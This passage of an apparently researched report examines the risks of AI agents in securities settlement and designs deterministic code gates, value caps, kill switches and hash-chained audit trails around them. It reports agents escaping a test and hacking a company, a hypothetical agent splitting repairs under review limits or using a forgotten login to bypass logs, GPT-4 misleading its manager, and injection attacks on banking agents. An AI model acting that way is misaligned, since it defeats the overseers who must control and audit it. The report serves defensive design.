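The bank responded by promising to replace more manual processes with automated ones. That makes sense, but this manual process was the fallback for an automated one that had got stuck. Staff who take over from a faulty agent will also be using unfamiliar screens, probably in a hurry, so a bank's plan to rely on them is much more credible if they practise.

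In 2020, Citigroup made a smaller but far more expensive mistake when it sent the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders about $900 million but meant to pay $7.8 million in interest. Lake reports that this led to a two-year legal battle and a $400 million fine. Citigroup could reverse the $81 trillion credit within hours because it moved only between two of the bank's own ledgers, whereas the Revlon money went to outside lenders, some of whom had reasons to keep it.

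### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the best-known crash involving automated trading. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their staff's report. On the afternoon of the crash, US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Many individual shares fell by more.

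At 14:32 Waddell & Reed, a financial firm in Kansas, had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), puts their value at over $4 billion. The program targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that it did so "without regard to price or time".

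The panic made the program sell faster because its sales were tied to volume, when a human trader would probably have slowed down or stopped. The rule sounds cautious because a large order does less damage in a busy market, but volume also rises when frightened traders sell, or when fast traders buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another. At 10,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 900 a minute and finish in 83 minutes, while at 40,000 it would sell 3,600 a minute and finish in 21. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the order took about 20 minutes.

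At 14:45 the exchange's software ended the fall in E-Mini futures by pausing trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Some shares kept falling for longer. The exchanges later cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from where the share had been trading, so an investor who sold at a 15 per cent loss had no remedy.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the program. WatersTechnology describes it as the trigger, and Mother Jones as the cause. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", because bad news from Europe had made traders nervous and sellers were already struggling to find buyers. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large orders he did not intend to have filled, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash.

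These explanations are compatible. The program's sales may have been enough to cause a crash only because the market was already weak, and Sarao's orders may have helped to weaken it. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see how much each contributed. The program did what its user had asked. The user had set no lowest price or minimum time, limits that an experienced trader would apply without being told but a program would not.

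### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in unusual detail, though Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in Knight's order router, software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

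It took several mistakes to cause the failure. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

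Between 08:01 and the market open at 09:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC found that acting on them, or having a second technician check the installation, could have prevented the event.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not tell the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have shown the problem at once.

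Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted positions growing as soon as the market opened. The positions appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

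Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Restoring an earlier version is usually a sensible first response, but here the earlier version contained the fault, and those servers began to send unwanted orders too.

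By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unwanted purchases worth about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales worth about $3.15 billion. It could reverse them only by trading again, at a loss of about 7 per cent. Other investors gained or lost as well. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the US market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

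When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, its staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it responded with changes aimed at that particular mistake. A firm could review an AI agent in the same way, testing every existing control without asking what the agent could do that none of them covers.

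### Crypto liquidations, October 2025

In the forced liquidations of October 2025, the software worked as its designers intended. Crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money and automatically close a position when its losses approach the amount the customer put up. A customer with $10,000 who borrows $90,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the customer's money, so the exchange's program sells shortly before that point. Nobody at the exchange decides on the sale, and it can happen while the customer is asleep.

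On 10 October prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Forced sales lower the price, which brings other customers to their limits, as in the simulated market where stop-loss orders triggered one another.

Under the crypto programs, customers have less chance to find cash than clearing house members do after a margin call. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary share trading, where customers usually borrow much less and exchanges can pause the market.

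### Noticing, stopping and reversing

| Case | When people noticed | How long it lasted | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York | By the next morning | About two days | Yes, with a central bank loan overnight |
| ASX | Within minutes | Three days | Yes, because nothing had settled |
| Citigroup | After 90 minutes | Several more hours | Yes, because the money stayed in the bank |
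| 2010 crash | Within minutes | 13 minutes until the futures pause | Only the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital | At the opening, after missing 97 emails | 45 minutes | No, it had to trade out at a loss |
| Crypto liquidations | No fault to notice | About a day | Customers had no general right to reversal |

In all three settlement cases, people took longer to fix the problem than to notice it (*d* was larger than *n* in the earlier inequality). Faster alarms would have saved ASX a few minutes out of three days. They would have helped Knight far more, but only if staff had acted on them before the market opened.

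Much of *d* was spent finding the cause. At Knight this was a mistake, because staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. The Bank of New York couldn't simply stop, because its customers' bonds kept arriving and it had to send them on. A firm therefore has to know beforehand whether it can safely stop each job it gives an agent. Working this out during a failure takes time, and at Knight each minute of trading cost about $10 million.

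Whether anyone could reverse the damage depended mostly on whether assets had reached somebody else, and much less on the size of the damage. The settlement record may look better than it is because the failures at ASX and the Bank of New York delayed correct transfers rather than sending wrong ones. An agent that sends wrong instructions could make mistakes more like the Revlon payment, at a speed closer to Knight's.

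### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

AI laboratories have already seen agents act outside their authorised limits. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CNA, which lists the incident among those that have heightened policymakers' concern. By OpenAI's account, many of its agents took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The test concerned hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a settlement agent would exceed its authority. But it does show that an agent's owner can learn what the agent did later than the victim does. If a bank learned of wrong transfers a week later, nearly all of them would already be final.

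Wang and Saxena note that agents already trade real money through services such as RockAlpha and Composer. Public reports do not reliably show how often such agents make serious mistakes. US banks do not have to tell regulators about errors they recover from, and the Citigroup credit became public only ten months later, through a newspaper's sources. A bank without a protocol for reporting AI failures may not know how many it has had. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting their failures.

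## Deterministic job design: letting the model propose and code decide

When Knight's unwanted positions passed the account's $2 million limit, no code stopped the router. A bank can repeat this mistake with an AI agent by putting its limits in the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a prompt can steer a model towards an acceptable plan but can't guarantee one. Deterministic job design puts the limits in ordinary code, which decides whether each action the model proposes goes ahead. The bank also divides the agent's work into jobs and fixes the inputs, steps and outputs of each in advance.

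The custodian's repair agent is a good test of this design. In the earlier examples, its permissions allowed it to cancel an awkward instruction or copy the other side's figures.

### One job: repairing an unmatched instruction

The bank first has to decide which failures the job covers. AFME, a trade association for Europe's wholesale banks, separates matched fails, which usually happen because the seller lacks the securities, from unmatched fails, where the two sides' instructions never agreed. Matched fails are the larger group, but editing an instruction can't fix a shortage of securities. AFME considers most unmatched fails preventable. The job therefore covers only unmatched instructions. If the client is short of shares, the case goes to a person, so the agent never needs to borrow them.

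The agent has tools to read the bank's instruction, the depository's reason for the mismatch, the client's confirmation of the trade, the client's list of approved accounts, and the counterparty's emails. It may use an email to work out what went wrong, but the corrected value must come from the confirmation or the approved list. Its only other tools let it send the counterparty a question on a fixed form and submit a proposal. It has no tool that sends, cancels or releases an instruction.

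A proposal is also a fixed form with the case number, the field to change, the old and new values, the record that supports the new value, and the version of each record the agent read. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking workflows that AI generates, uses a similar form. To correct an account, the agent picks an entry from the approved list, so it can't invent or mistype an account number.

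Each case is always in one of five states.

| State | Meaning | Who can move the case on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent is preparing a proposal | The checking code |
| Held | The corrected instruction is at the depository but cannot settle | The release program or a reviewer |
| Released | The instruction can settle | The depository |
| Settled | The transfer is final and the job is over | Nobody |
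| Manual | A person has taken over and the agent's job is over | Bank staff |

The release program is separate software with its own credentials, which the agent can't use. It compares the depository's copy of the instruction with the client's confirmation. Large repairs also need a human reviewer. A person takes over a case after two rejected proposals, or at 23:30 if it is still open. The limit of two matters because an agent that can keep trying may eventually find a faulty proposal that passes.

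Existing settlement software restricts actions by state. DTCC's *Settlement Instruction Manager* lets users amend an instruction only when it is in one of five states, including "awaiting release" and "failed validation". But a command can affect more than the instruction it names. According to DTCC's user help page *Cancel Instruction(s)*, cancelling one instruction cancels every instruction associated with the same allocation. The checking code therefore has to list everything a command would affect before approving it.

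In much of Europe, a repair takes two actions. Many depositories there settle on T2S, a platform provided by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks. Under version 8.2 of the ECB's *T2S User Requirements*, a bank can amend only process indicators, such as an instruction's priority. To correct a quantity, it has to cancel the instruction and send a new one. If the old instruction matches while the agent is preparing the correction, the bank can no longer cancel it alone.

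### What the code checks

In outline, the code looks like this:

```
decide(proposal):
    if this correction already has a verdict:     return it
    if the stop flag is on:                       return WAIT
    read the current records                      # not the agent's copy
    if they changed since the agent read them:    return RETRY
    if any check fails or gives no answer:        return MANUAL
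        mandate:       this field, this client, not yet matched
        account:       on the client's approved list
        counterparty:  same firm as in the trade
        value:         equals the client's confirmation
        sanctions:     clear
        duplicates:    no other live instruction for this trade
        size:          within the limit for one repair
    if unreviewed total + this repair > $200m:    return WAIT
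    in one step: save verdict, new total and outgoing command
    return ACCEPTED

send(command):                                    # safe to repeat
    cancel the old instruction; if refused, go to MANUAL
    send the new instruction ON HOLD
```

Suppose again that the client sold 1,000 shares and the broker's instruction is for 10,000. The agent can't copy the broker's figure, because the client's confirmation shows 1,000. It can't remove the mismatch by cancelling, because the code cancels only as part of a replacement. It can ask the broker or leave the case to a person.

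T2S would not have caught the copied figure, because only the bank has the record of what its client wanted. T2S checks, among other things, that the sender may use the account and that the security and currency are valid, and an instruction to deliver 9,000 shares too many would pass all of these checks.

The code rereads the records because a proposal that was right when the agent made it can be wrong a minute later. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) measures how often a gate lets through outdated actions and how often it lets through valid ones. Both measures are necessary because a gate that refuses everything would never let an outdated action through, but would also block every valid one.

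An advantage of checking with a rule engine instead of a second language model is that anyone can reproduce the verdict later. Language models are also weak at computation, which rules do well. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) tested leading models on financial recommendations and found that inadmissible ones came mainly from faulty computation rather than poor judgement.

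The best measurements of such gates come from outside settlement. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested their own system on simulated customer service desks. On the airline desk, the gate cut the share of the agent's attempts to change a booking or similar record that broke the written policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and the agent completed more of its tasks. On the retail desk, the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. In a set of banking tasks, attacks hidden in text the agent read succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time without the gate and never with it. But in the absence of attacks, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. It blocked one legitimate payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

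*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a gate for crypto trading that can allow an order, block it or reduce it to a safe size. But a settlement gate can't usefully cut an instruction from 10,000 shares to 5,000, because the smaller instruction would no longer match the other side's.

### Sending an instruction once

Suppose the bank sends a corrected instruction and the connection drops before the depository replies. The bank doesn't know whether the instruction arrived. If it sends another, the client may deliver twice.

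An instruction is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. T2S makes this possible by rejecting any instruction that reuses one of the sender's references, if the earlier instruction is still live or was settled or cancelled in the past three months. But a copy with a new reference looks like a new trade. It will usually stay unmatched, but it could match a different trade between the same firms for the same quantity and price. If a cash payment has no matching step, the duplicate may be paid.

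The code therefore builds the reference from the case number and the correction number, so the model never chooses it. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes how to make the rest of the process safe to repeat. The code saves its verdict and the outgoing command together, and a separate program sends the command. If that program crashes, it can restart from the saved command without asking the agent for a new proposal, which might differ. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a retry returns the signed result of the first attempt without acting again.

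### Which parts have to be deterministic

A model's output is deterministic if the same prompt always produces the same text. This is hard to achieve, and the repair job doesn't need it. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced identical outputs on financial tasks with deliberate randomness turned off. Larger models were less consistent, so a bank that insisted on identical outputs might end up with a weaker model. A deterministic model could also misread a certain kind of email and produce the same wrong quantity every time. Similarly, Davidovic and Tourpe argue that a more predictable model is still not bound by rules.

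The check must be deterministic, so that the same proposal and records always lead to the same verdict. The workflow must be too, so that no proposal can skip the sanctions check or go straight from open to released. Within those limits, the agent can take any route. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose this arrangement for regulated software development. They let the model's work vary but fix the conditions for accepting it before the run begins. They note that the check may have to come before the action when the effect can't be reversed.

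Fixing the order of an agent's steps is not enough to make its behaviour reproducible. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that repeated a task usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in different values. In a settlement instruction, those values are the accounts and quantities. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a fixed set of states made behaviour more reproducible in one of four test cases and less so in two. All four became fully reproducible once code checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool call. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a bank should measure the effect of each constraint rather than assume that more structure helps.

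### A cap on unreviewed value

The checks catch only the errors somebody foresaw. To limit the rest, the bank caps the total value of repairs that go out before a person has reviewed them. The agent makes 40 repairs a minute with an average value of $2 million, or $80 million a minute, so it reaches a cap of $200 million after

$200 million ÷ $80 million per minute = 2.5 minutes.

By then it has made 100 repairs. If 5 per cent of them are wrong despite the checks, the expected value of the wrong repairs is $10 million. If a software update has corrupted every repair and the checks miss it, the value is $200 million. In the earlier example, where staff took 15 minutes to stop the agent, the figures were $60 million and $1.2 billion. The cap applies even if nobody has noticed a problem, and a faster agent would only reach it sooner.

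The drawback is that the agent stops often. Six reviewers who take three minutes over each repair can check two a minute, so checking all 100 would take 50 minutes, and the agent would spend about 95 per cent of its time waiting. If they check five out of every 100 and then approve the whole batch, each stop lasts three minutes, but the agent still stops about 87 times in an eight-hour shift and works less than half of the time.

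Checking five of the 100 repairs is certain to reveal a fault that corrupts them all, so it protects the bank against the $200 million case. It gives little protection in the $10 million case, where only 5 per cent of the repairs are wrong, because the five checked will contain no error 77 per cent of the time.

A higher cap stops the agent less often but increases exposure proportionally. A bank that could not afford to lose more than $50 million would need a $50 million cap to be safe in the worst case, and its agent would reach that cap every 37.5 seconds.

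### Releasing repairs in stages

Each repair goes out on hold, so it can match the counterparty's instruction but can't settle until the release program or a reviewer releases it.

The releasing authority should work from different records than the agent does. At Citigroup, the second employee looked at the same entry as the first and missed the same zeros. T2S also lets a depository set conditions for holding instructions, and only that depository can then release them. That hold would still work if the bank had lost control of its own release credentials.

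The bank can also release repairs in growing batches. After a software update, it might release ten and have people check them all before releasing more. The check takes six reviewers six minutes. If the update has corrupted everything, the bank sends out $20 million in error instead of $200 million. Large deliveries can also go in parts. The ECB's T2S change request, *T2S 0653 URD*, describes a "partial release" of a held instruction, which T2S would put back on hold if either side applied a new hold.

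Holding an instruction can delay its settlement or make it fail. PostTrade 360's *ECSDA aim for good enough not perfection in settlement efficiency* reports that European depositories named on-hold instructions as one of the three most common reasons for failed settlement. The effect also depends on the time of day. The EU T+1 Industry Committee's *EU T+1 Securities Settlement Handbook* (2026) states that, after the move to T+1, instructions that miss the 23:59 deadline will go into the next available settlement run. A repair that staff release in the morning can therefore still settle on the intended day, though perhaps too late for a client that needed the shares for another delivery.

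### Stopping the agent and finishing its work

A message telling an agent to stop can't serve as a kill switch, because it has to wait for the model to process it. The TradingAgents design needs four minutes or more to make a decision. In that time, a repair agent without a cap would send at least 160 more repairs, worth $320 million.

The repair job's kill switch is the stop flag in the pseudocode, which the code reads before every decision. A second control withdraws the credentials that the sending program uses at the depository. Neither control calls the model. Once the flag is on, a script puts released but unsettled instructions back on hold, but it cannot reverse transfers that have settled. The switch also fails if the agent has another way to reach the depository, such as a forgotten browser login that somebody gave it for testing.

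Both people and code should be able to trigger the switch. The code can set the flag when rejections jump or when the depository's statement differs from the bank's records. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the agents' effect on crashes.

If the agent stops at 21:00, the six reviewers have to take over its work, with 179 minutes left until the 23:59 deadline. In that time they can make 358 repairs by hand, which is 5 per cent of the 7,160 the agent would have made, so they need a rule for choosing cases. Each case has a recorded state, so they can skip those already on hold and sort the open ones by value and by the harm a delay would do. If the largest 5 per cent of cases account for half of the value, the reviewers can cover half of the value by repairing those cases.

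The remaining instructions stay unmatched and may fail, which costs money but sends nothing to the wrong firm. Repair is a relatively safe job for an agent because stopping leaves the assets where they are. The clearing member's collateral agent needs a fallback that acts, because a missed margin call can put the firm in default. For example, a fixed rule could pledge the firm's own government bonds from a reserve account until staff take over. The firm would have to keep enough bonds idle to cover a large call.

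### The case for simple settlement systems

In Digital Assets Edge's *The Intelligence Problem*, three software executives argue that agents should work only outside the settlement system. Robin Hasson of SmartStream wants the systems that move assets kept "deliberately dumb", with code checking every proposal before it takes effect. Tony Livesey of AutoRek would not let AI make the final decision on limits, settlement instructions or legal finality. Itai Turbahn of Fireblocks says the agent should propose and a policy layer should enforce.

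All three companies sell software for the layer they recommend, so their agreement is weak evidence. Duco, another vendor, has built something close to this design. According to A-Team Insight's *Duco Unveils Tool-Surface Architecture to Make Agents Auditable in Post-Trade*, agents call nearly 200 fixed tools, while conventional code does the matching and applies the rules. One reason for the split, Duco's chief executive says, is that the company takes in more than a billion records a day, and putting them through a model would be very expensive and cause hallucinations. Ten clients were using the product at its launch, and he said "we don't know yet" when asked how it had affected their daily work.

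The argument doesn't depend on the vendors. A faulty agent inside a depository could harm every participant at once, whereas one at a bank harms that bank and the firms it deals with. If the depository could reinterpret instructions, no participant would know in advance what its instructions would do. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that agents could do limited work at the settlement layer, such as reconciliation, but with some loss of legal certainty.

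Calling existing systems "dumb" understates their complexity, though. *Toward reducing the operational risk of emerging technologies adoption in central counterparties* describes clearing platforms as already extremely complex and partly nondeterministic, because many processes run in parallel across different machines. Removing one user was enough to stop ASX's settlement system, which had no AI in it. Keeping agents out avoids adding another source of failure, but the platform still needs thorough testing.

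### Agents on programmable ledgers

The rival proposal would let agents settle directly on a programmable ledger, a shared record of ownership that can run small programs called smart contracts. Each agent would act through a wallet, which holds assets and signs transfers. Gong would give the wallet spending caps, lists of approved counterparties and permitted assets, time limits and a way to revoke its authority. The ledger would enforce these controls even if the bank's other software went wrong.

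This has advantages over the repair job. The check sits with the asset, so a forgotten login can't be used to bypass it. If both firms work from one shared record, they can avoid many of the mismatches the repair agent handles. The case is stronger still for small purchases. Gong gives the example of a risk agent that needs a price feed, for which opening an account and approving an invoice would take far too long.

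The disadvantage is that the time for correction, *w*, may shrink to seconds. A smart contract can enforce a cap, but as Gong points out, it can't detect whether a malicious web page has manipulated the agent. The counterparty's listing in a public registry doesn't prove much either. Gong cites research that found many entries in one agent registry were placeholders.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for agent commerce, adds that direct settlement between agents removes the chance to dispute a transaction, which card customers have. It assumes a $200 loss for each defective delivery that is paid for. For the baseline, the language model Mistral Large, it estimates a loss of about $8,700 per 10,000 settlements if 0.5 per cent are defective, and $347,000 if 20 per cent are, which implies that about 87 per cent of defective deliveries are paid for. *RAILS* puts its own losses at zero,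 but that is a claim about its own product, and nobody has historical data on how often agents buy the wrong thing.

Gong favours a hybrid that enforces hard limits on the ledger and handles judgements that need context off it, partly because rules on a ledger can be rigid, costly and too public. That seems right for small digital purchases. For a custodian's securities, the smart contract would also need a delay before large transfers become final, which would give up some of the speed that made the ledger attractive.

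### Where the design fails

A valid instruction can still be wrong. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, at the attacker's request, the agent paid someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The repair agent could likewise deliver shares to the wrong one of a client's three funds, since all three accounts are on the approved list. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) notes that a properly signed authorisation can support a false claim if an attacker controls the signers. And if the fund manager in the first example confirmed 10,000 shares by mistake, the code would enforce that number.

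Many small actions can pass under a limit that would stop a large one. If repairs above $10 million need a reviewer, an agent could split a $36 million repair into four of $9 million. It might do so without intending to avoid review, because smaller deliveries are often easier to settle. The code should therefore add up the day's repairs by client, counterparty and security. A dollar cap also misses widespread small errors. Ten thousand wrong repairs of $2,000 each come to $20 million, a tenth of a $200 million cap, but could leave 10,000 clients with the wrong holdings, so the bank should also cap the number of repairs. Twenty agents with separate $200 million caps could have $4 billion outstanding, so they should all share one cap.

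The rules may be faulty. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into code and found that many of the rules could not work. One required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the two look-up tools it needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft rules for the airline and 13 per cent for the retailer. Another rule looked sound but, when replayed over past conversations, refused 95.9 per cent of the calls in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. A bank could replay its rules over last year's repairs in the same way. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) requires a formal proof that each financial action satisfies the rules, but such a proof does not show whether the rules are the right ones.

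Staff will soon complain about a rule that is too strict. Nobody complains about one that is too loose.

Old data causes similar trouble. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes financial agents that find the right record but use it after it has expired. For example, they may rely on a list of holdings from before a portfolio changed. Deterministic code makes the same mistake if its source is out of date. If a client closes an account at noon but the approved list updates at midnight, the code will approve the closed account every time until then.

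The bank will also be under pressure to loosen the limits. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that the friction of formal rules was a critical challenge in field tests. A manager who sees 87 stops a shift has a good reason to double the cap, and may double it again after six quiet months. At $1.2 billion, the cap would let the agent send as much without review as it could have sent with no cap in the 15 minutes staff took to stop it. Someone outside the settlement desk should have to approve each increase, and the increase should expire unless that person renews it.

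Finally, the market may fail even if every bank follows its rules. Suppose twenty custodians buy their account data from the same supplier, and at 23:00 the supplier publishes a file with a missing column. The account check can't return a result, so every bank's code sends its repairs for manual handling, as it should. By 23:30 the twenty banks have 24,000 cases waiting for 120 people, and firms that were counting on those securities can't make their own deliveries. Each bank sees only its own queue, but the depository can see unmatched instructions building up across all of them and may be able to extend the deadline. Even so, clearing the backlog would take ten hours at two repairs a minute per bank.

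## Audit trails: what a record can prove and what it cannot prevent

The morning after such a night, each custodian has to work out which repairs its agent sent before the account check failed, and whether any of them were wrong. This requires an audit trail, which is a protected, time-ordered record that lets someone reconstruct an action and its authorisation. Investigators use the trail to find out what happened, and managers and courts use it to decide who was responsible. Staff may also hope to use it to spot a fault in time to stop it, which is much harder.

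### The record of one repair

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong argues that once an agent can initiate a payment, market participants need to know who authorised it, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether that counterparty delivered, and how to reconstruct the action afterwards.

Suppose a client sold 1,000 shares and the broker's instruction is for 1,000, but the custodian's is for 100. The record of the repair might look like this.

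| Part of the record | Entry for case 4417 |
|---|---|
| Instruction received | 21:14:02: repair a quantity mismatch, under the repair mandate |
| Data seen | Bank's instruction (100 shares), client's confirmation (1,000), broker's email of 20:51, each saved in full |
| Versions | Model, prompt, list of tools and checking rules, each with a version number |
| Tool calls | Read instruction, read confirmation, read email, submit proposal |
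| Proposal | Change quantity from 100 to 1,000, supported by the confirmation |
| Checks | Mandate, account, counterparty, value, sanctions, duplicates, size and daily total: all passed |
| Message sent | 21:14:09: cancel old instruction, send new one on hold |
| Depository's reply | 21:14:11: old instruction cancelled, new one accepted and matched |
| Approver | 21:16:40: release program (no human reviewer needed for this size) |
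| Outcome | 22:05:00: settled |

The bank saves copies of the email and the confirmation as the agent received them, because a linked document might later change. It also saves the version numbers, because a new prompt or tool can change what an agent does.

The agent shouldn't write this record itself. In Duco's post-trade product, the software logs every tool call an agent makes, according to A-Team Insight. Duco's chief executive says that if the model did all the work, there would be "no audit trail of how any of the decisions were made". But even a complete log of tool calls records only what the agent did, not how it chose each call, because that choice happened inside the model.

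The program that sends instructions should block any it cannot log first. Otherwise, a full disk could leave the agent working with no record.

### Clocks, storage and hashes

The times in the record come from several clocks. Suppose the client closes an account at 12:00:00 by the client database's clock, and the agent reads the list of approved accounts at 12:00:01 by its own. If each clock may be wrong by a second, nobody can tell which happened first. If every clock is accurate to within *ε*, an investigator can be sure of the order only when two timestamps differ by more than 2*ε*. Firms therefore synchronise their clocks to a common reference. Within a single system, they can avoid the problem by numbering the records.

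Write-once storage accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. If staff find a mistake in a record, they add a correction and the original stays. This prevents a manager from altering records to hide an embarrassing mistake, unless the manager persuades whoever runs the storage to help.

Hash chaining makes such tampering detectable. A hash function, *H*, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. The logging software joins each record to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

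*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ record *i*),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Each record is a number, and the chain starts with a hash of 1. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after changing 1,000 to 10,000 |
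|---|---|---|---|
| Old quantity | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| New quantity | 1,000 | 3 | 79 |
| Release approved | 1 | 22 | 69 |

Suppose an auditor writes down the last hash, 22, that night. If somebody later changes the quantity from 1,000 shares to 10,000, the auditor recalculates the chain, gets 69, and knows that the log has changed. The toy function is easy to cheat, because 1,097 shares would give the same hash as 1,000. For a real hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same hash.

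An insider who controls the whole log could change the quantity and recalculate every later hash, leaving a chain that looks sound. The auditor can catch this only by keeping the original hash, 22, where the insider can't reach it. A bank might send its latest hash to an outside auditor every minute. The insider could then rewrite undetected only the records made since the last hash was sent, or up to 40 repairs if the log records 40 a minute.

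### Records that were false or missing from the start

If the agent wrongly marks a case as resolved, a sound chain proves only that nobody has changed the word "resolved" since.

The chain also can't reveal an instruction that was never logged. Suppose the agent uses a forgotten test login to send three instructions through the depository's website. They bypass the logging software, so the numbering in the log has no gap. But the depository keeps its own list. If that list shows 19,203 instructions from the bank and the bank's log shows 19,200, the bank knows it has three to explain.

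Comparisons like this are only as reliable as the two sets of records. Both parties to a derivatives contract in the EU generally have to report it, yet in mid-2024 about 30 per cent of reports were unpaired, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From ESMA’s 2025 Report On Quality And Use Of Data*. By early 2026, after regulators had standardised the format, the figure was 10 to 12 per cent. Even at that rate, three rogue instructions would be hidden among some 2,000 discrepancies. The records of a custodian and a depository should match far more often, because both log the same messages.

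### Running the model again

An investigator may want to rerun the agent on the saved inputs. The checking code will give the same result, but a language model may give a different answer.

An investigator who reruns a model on the recorded inputs may not get the same answer. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the answer can differ, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the sums. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model does billions of sums, and their order can depend on what else the server is processing. A tiny difference may change which word the model chooses, and the rest of its answer may then differ too. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version the agent used before the investigation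 starts.

The bank therefore has to save the agent's original output. Rerunning the agent can still help find the cause of an error. If the agent picks the wrong account in 40 of 100 reruns with the broker's email, and in none of 100 without it, the email almost certainly contributed to the error.

### What the agent says about its reasons

The log entry showing that the agent opened the client's confirmation at 21:14:04 is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation that it "relied on the confirmation." Software outside the model recorded the call as it happened, whereas the explanation was generated by the model itself and may not describe how the model reached its proposal.

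In the insider-trading experiment, GPT-4's explanation to its manager would have misled an investigator who had nothing else. An investigator who also had records of the messages and the trade could have seen that the tip arrived before the trade.

An agent's explanation can mislead even when the agent has no wish to deceive. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Luna usually said it was holding its shares after two hoaxes because the news needed confirmation, yet it usually sold after a report that had no source. Luna may have had some reason to treat the cases differently, but a need for confirmation can't have been the whole reason. The tests don't show how often a settlement agent's stated reasons would be wrong, but they do show that a bank should check those reasons against what the agent did before accepting them.

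The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommended explanations that trace an agent's intermediate steps and reasoning paths, not only its final output, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For a language model, the logged steps deserve much more weight than the stated reasoning. But a log can show that the agent opened an email without showing whether the email affected its proposal.

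An agent's stated reasons are still worth saving as leads. If an agent writes that it will wait until the reviewers have gone home, someone should investigate. But if a bank scores an agent on how convincing its explanations are, the agent will probably produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

### Who authorised it

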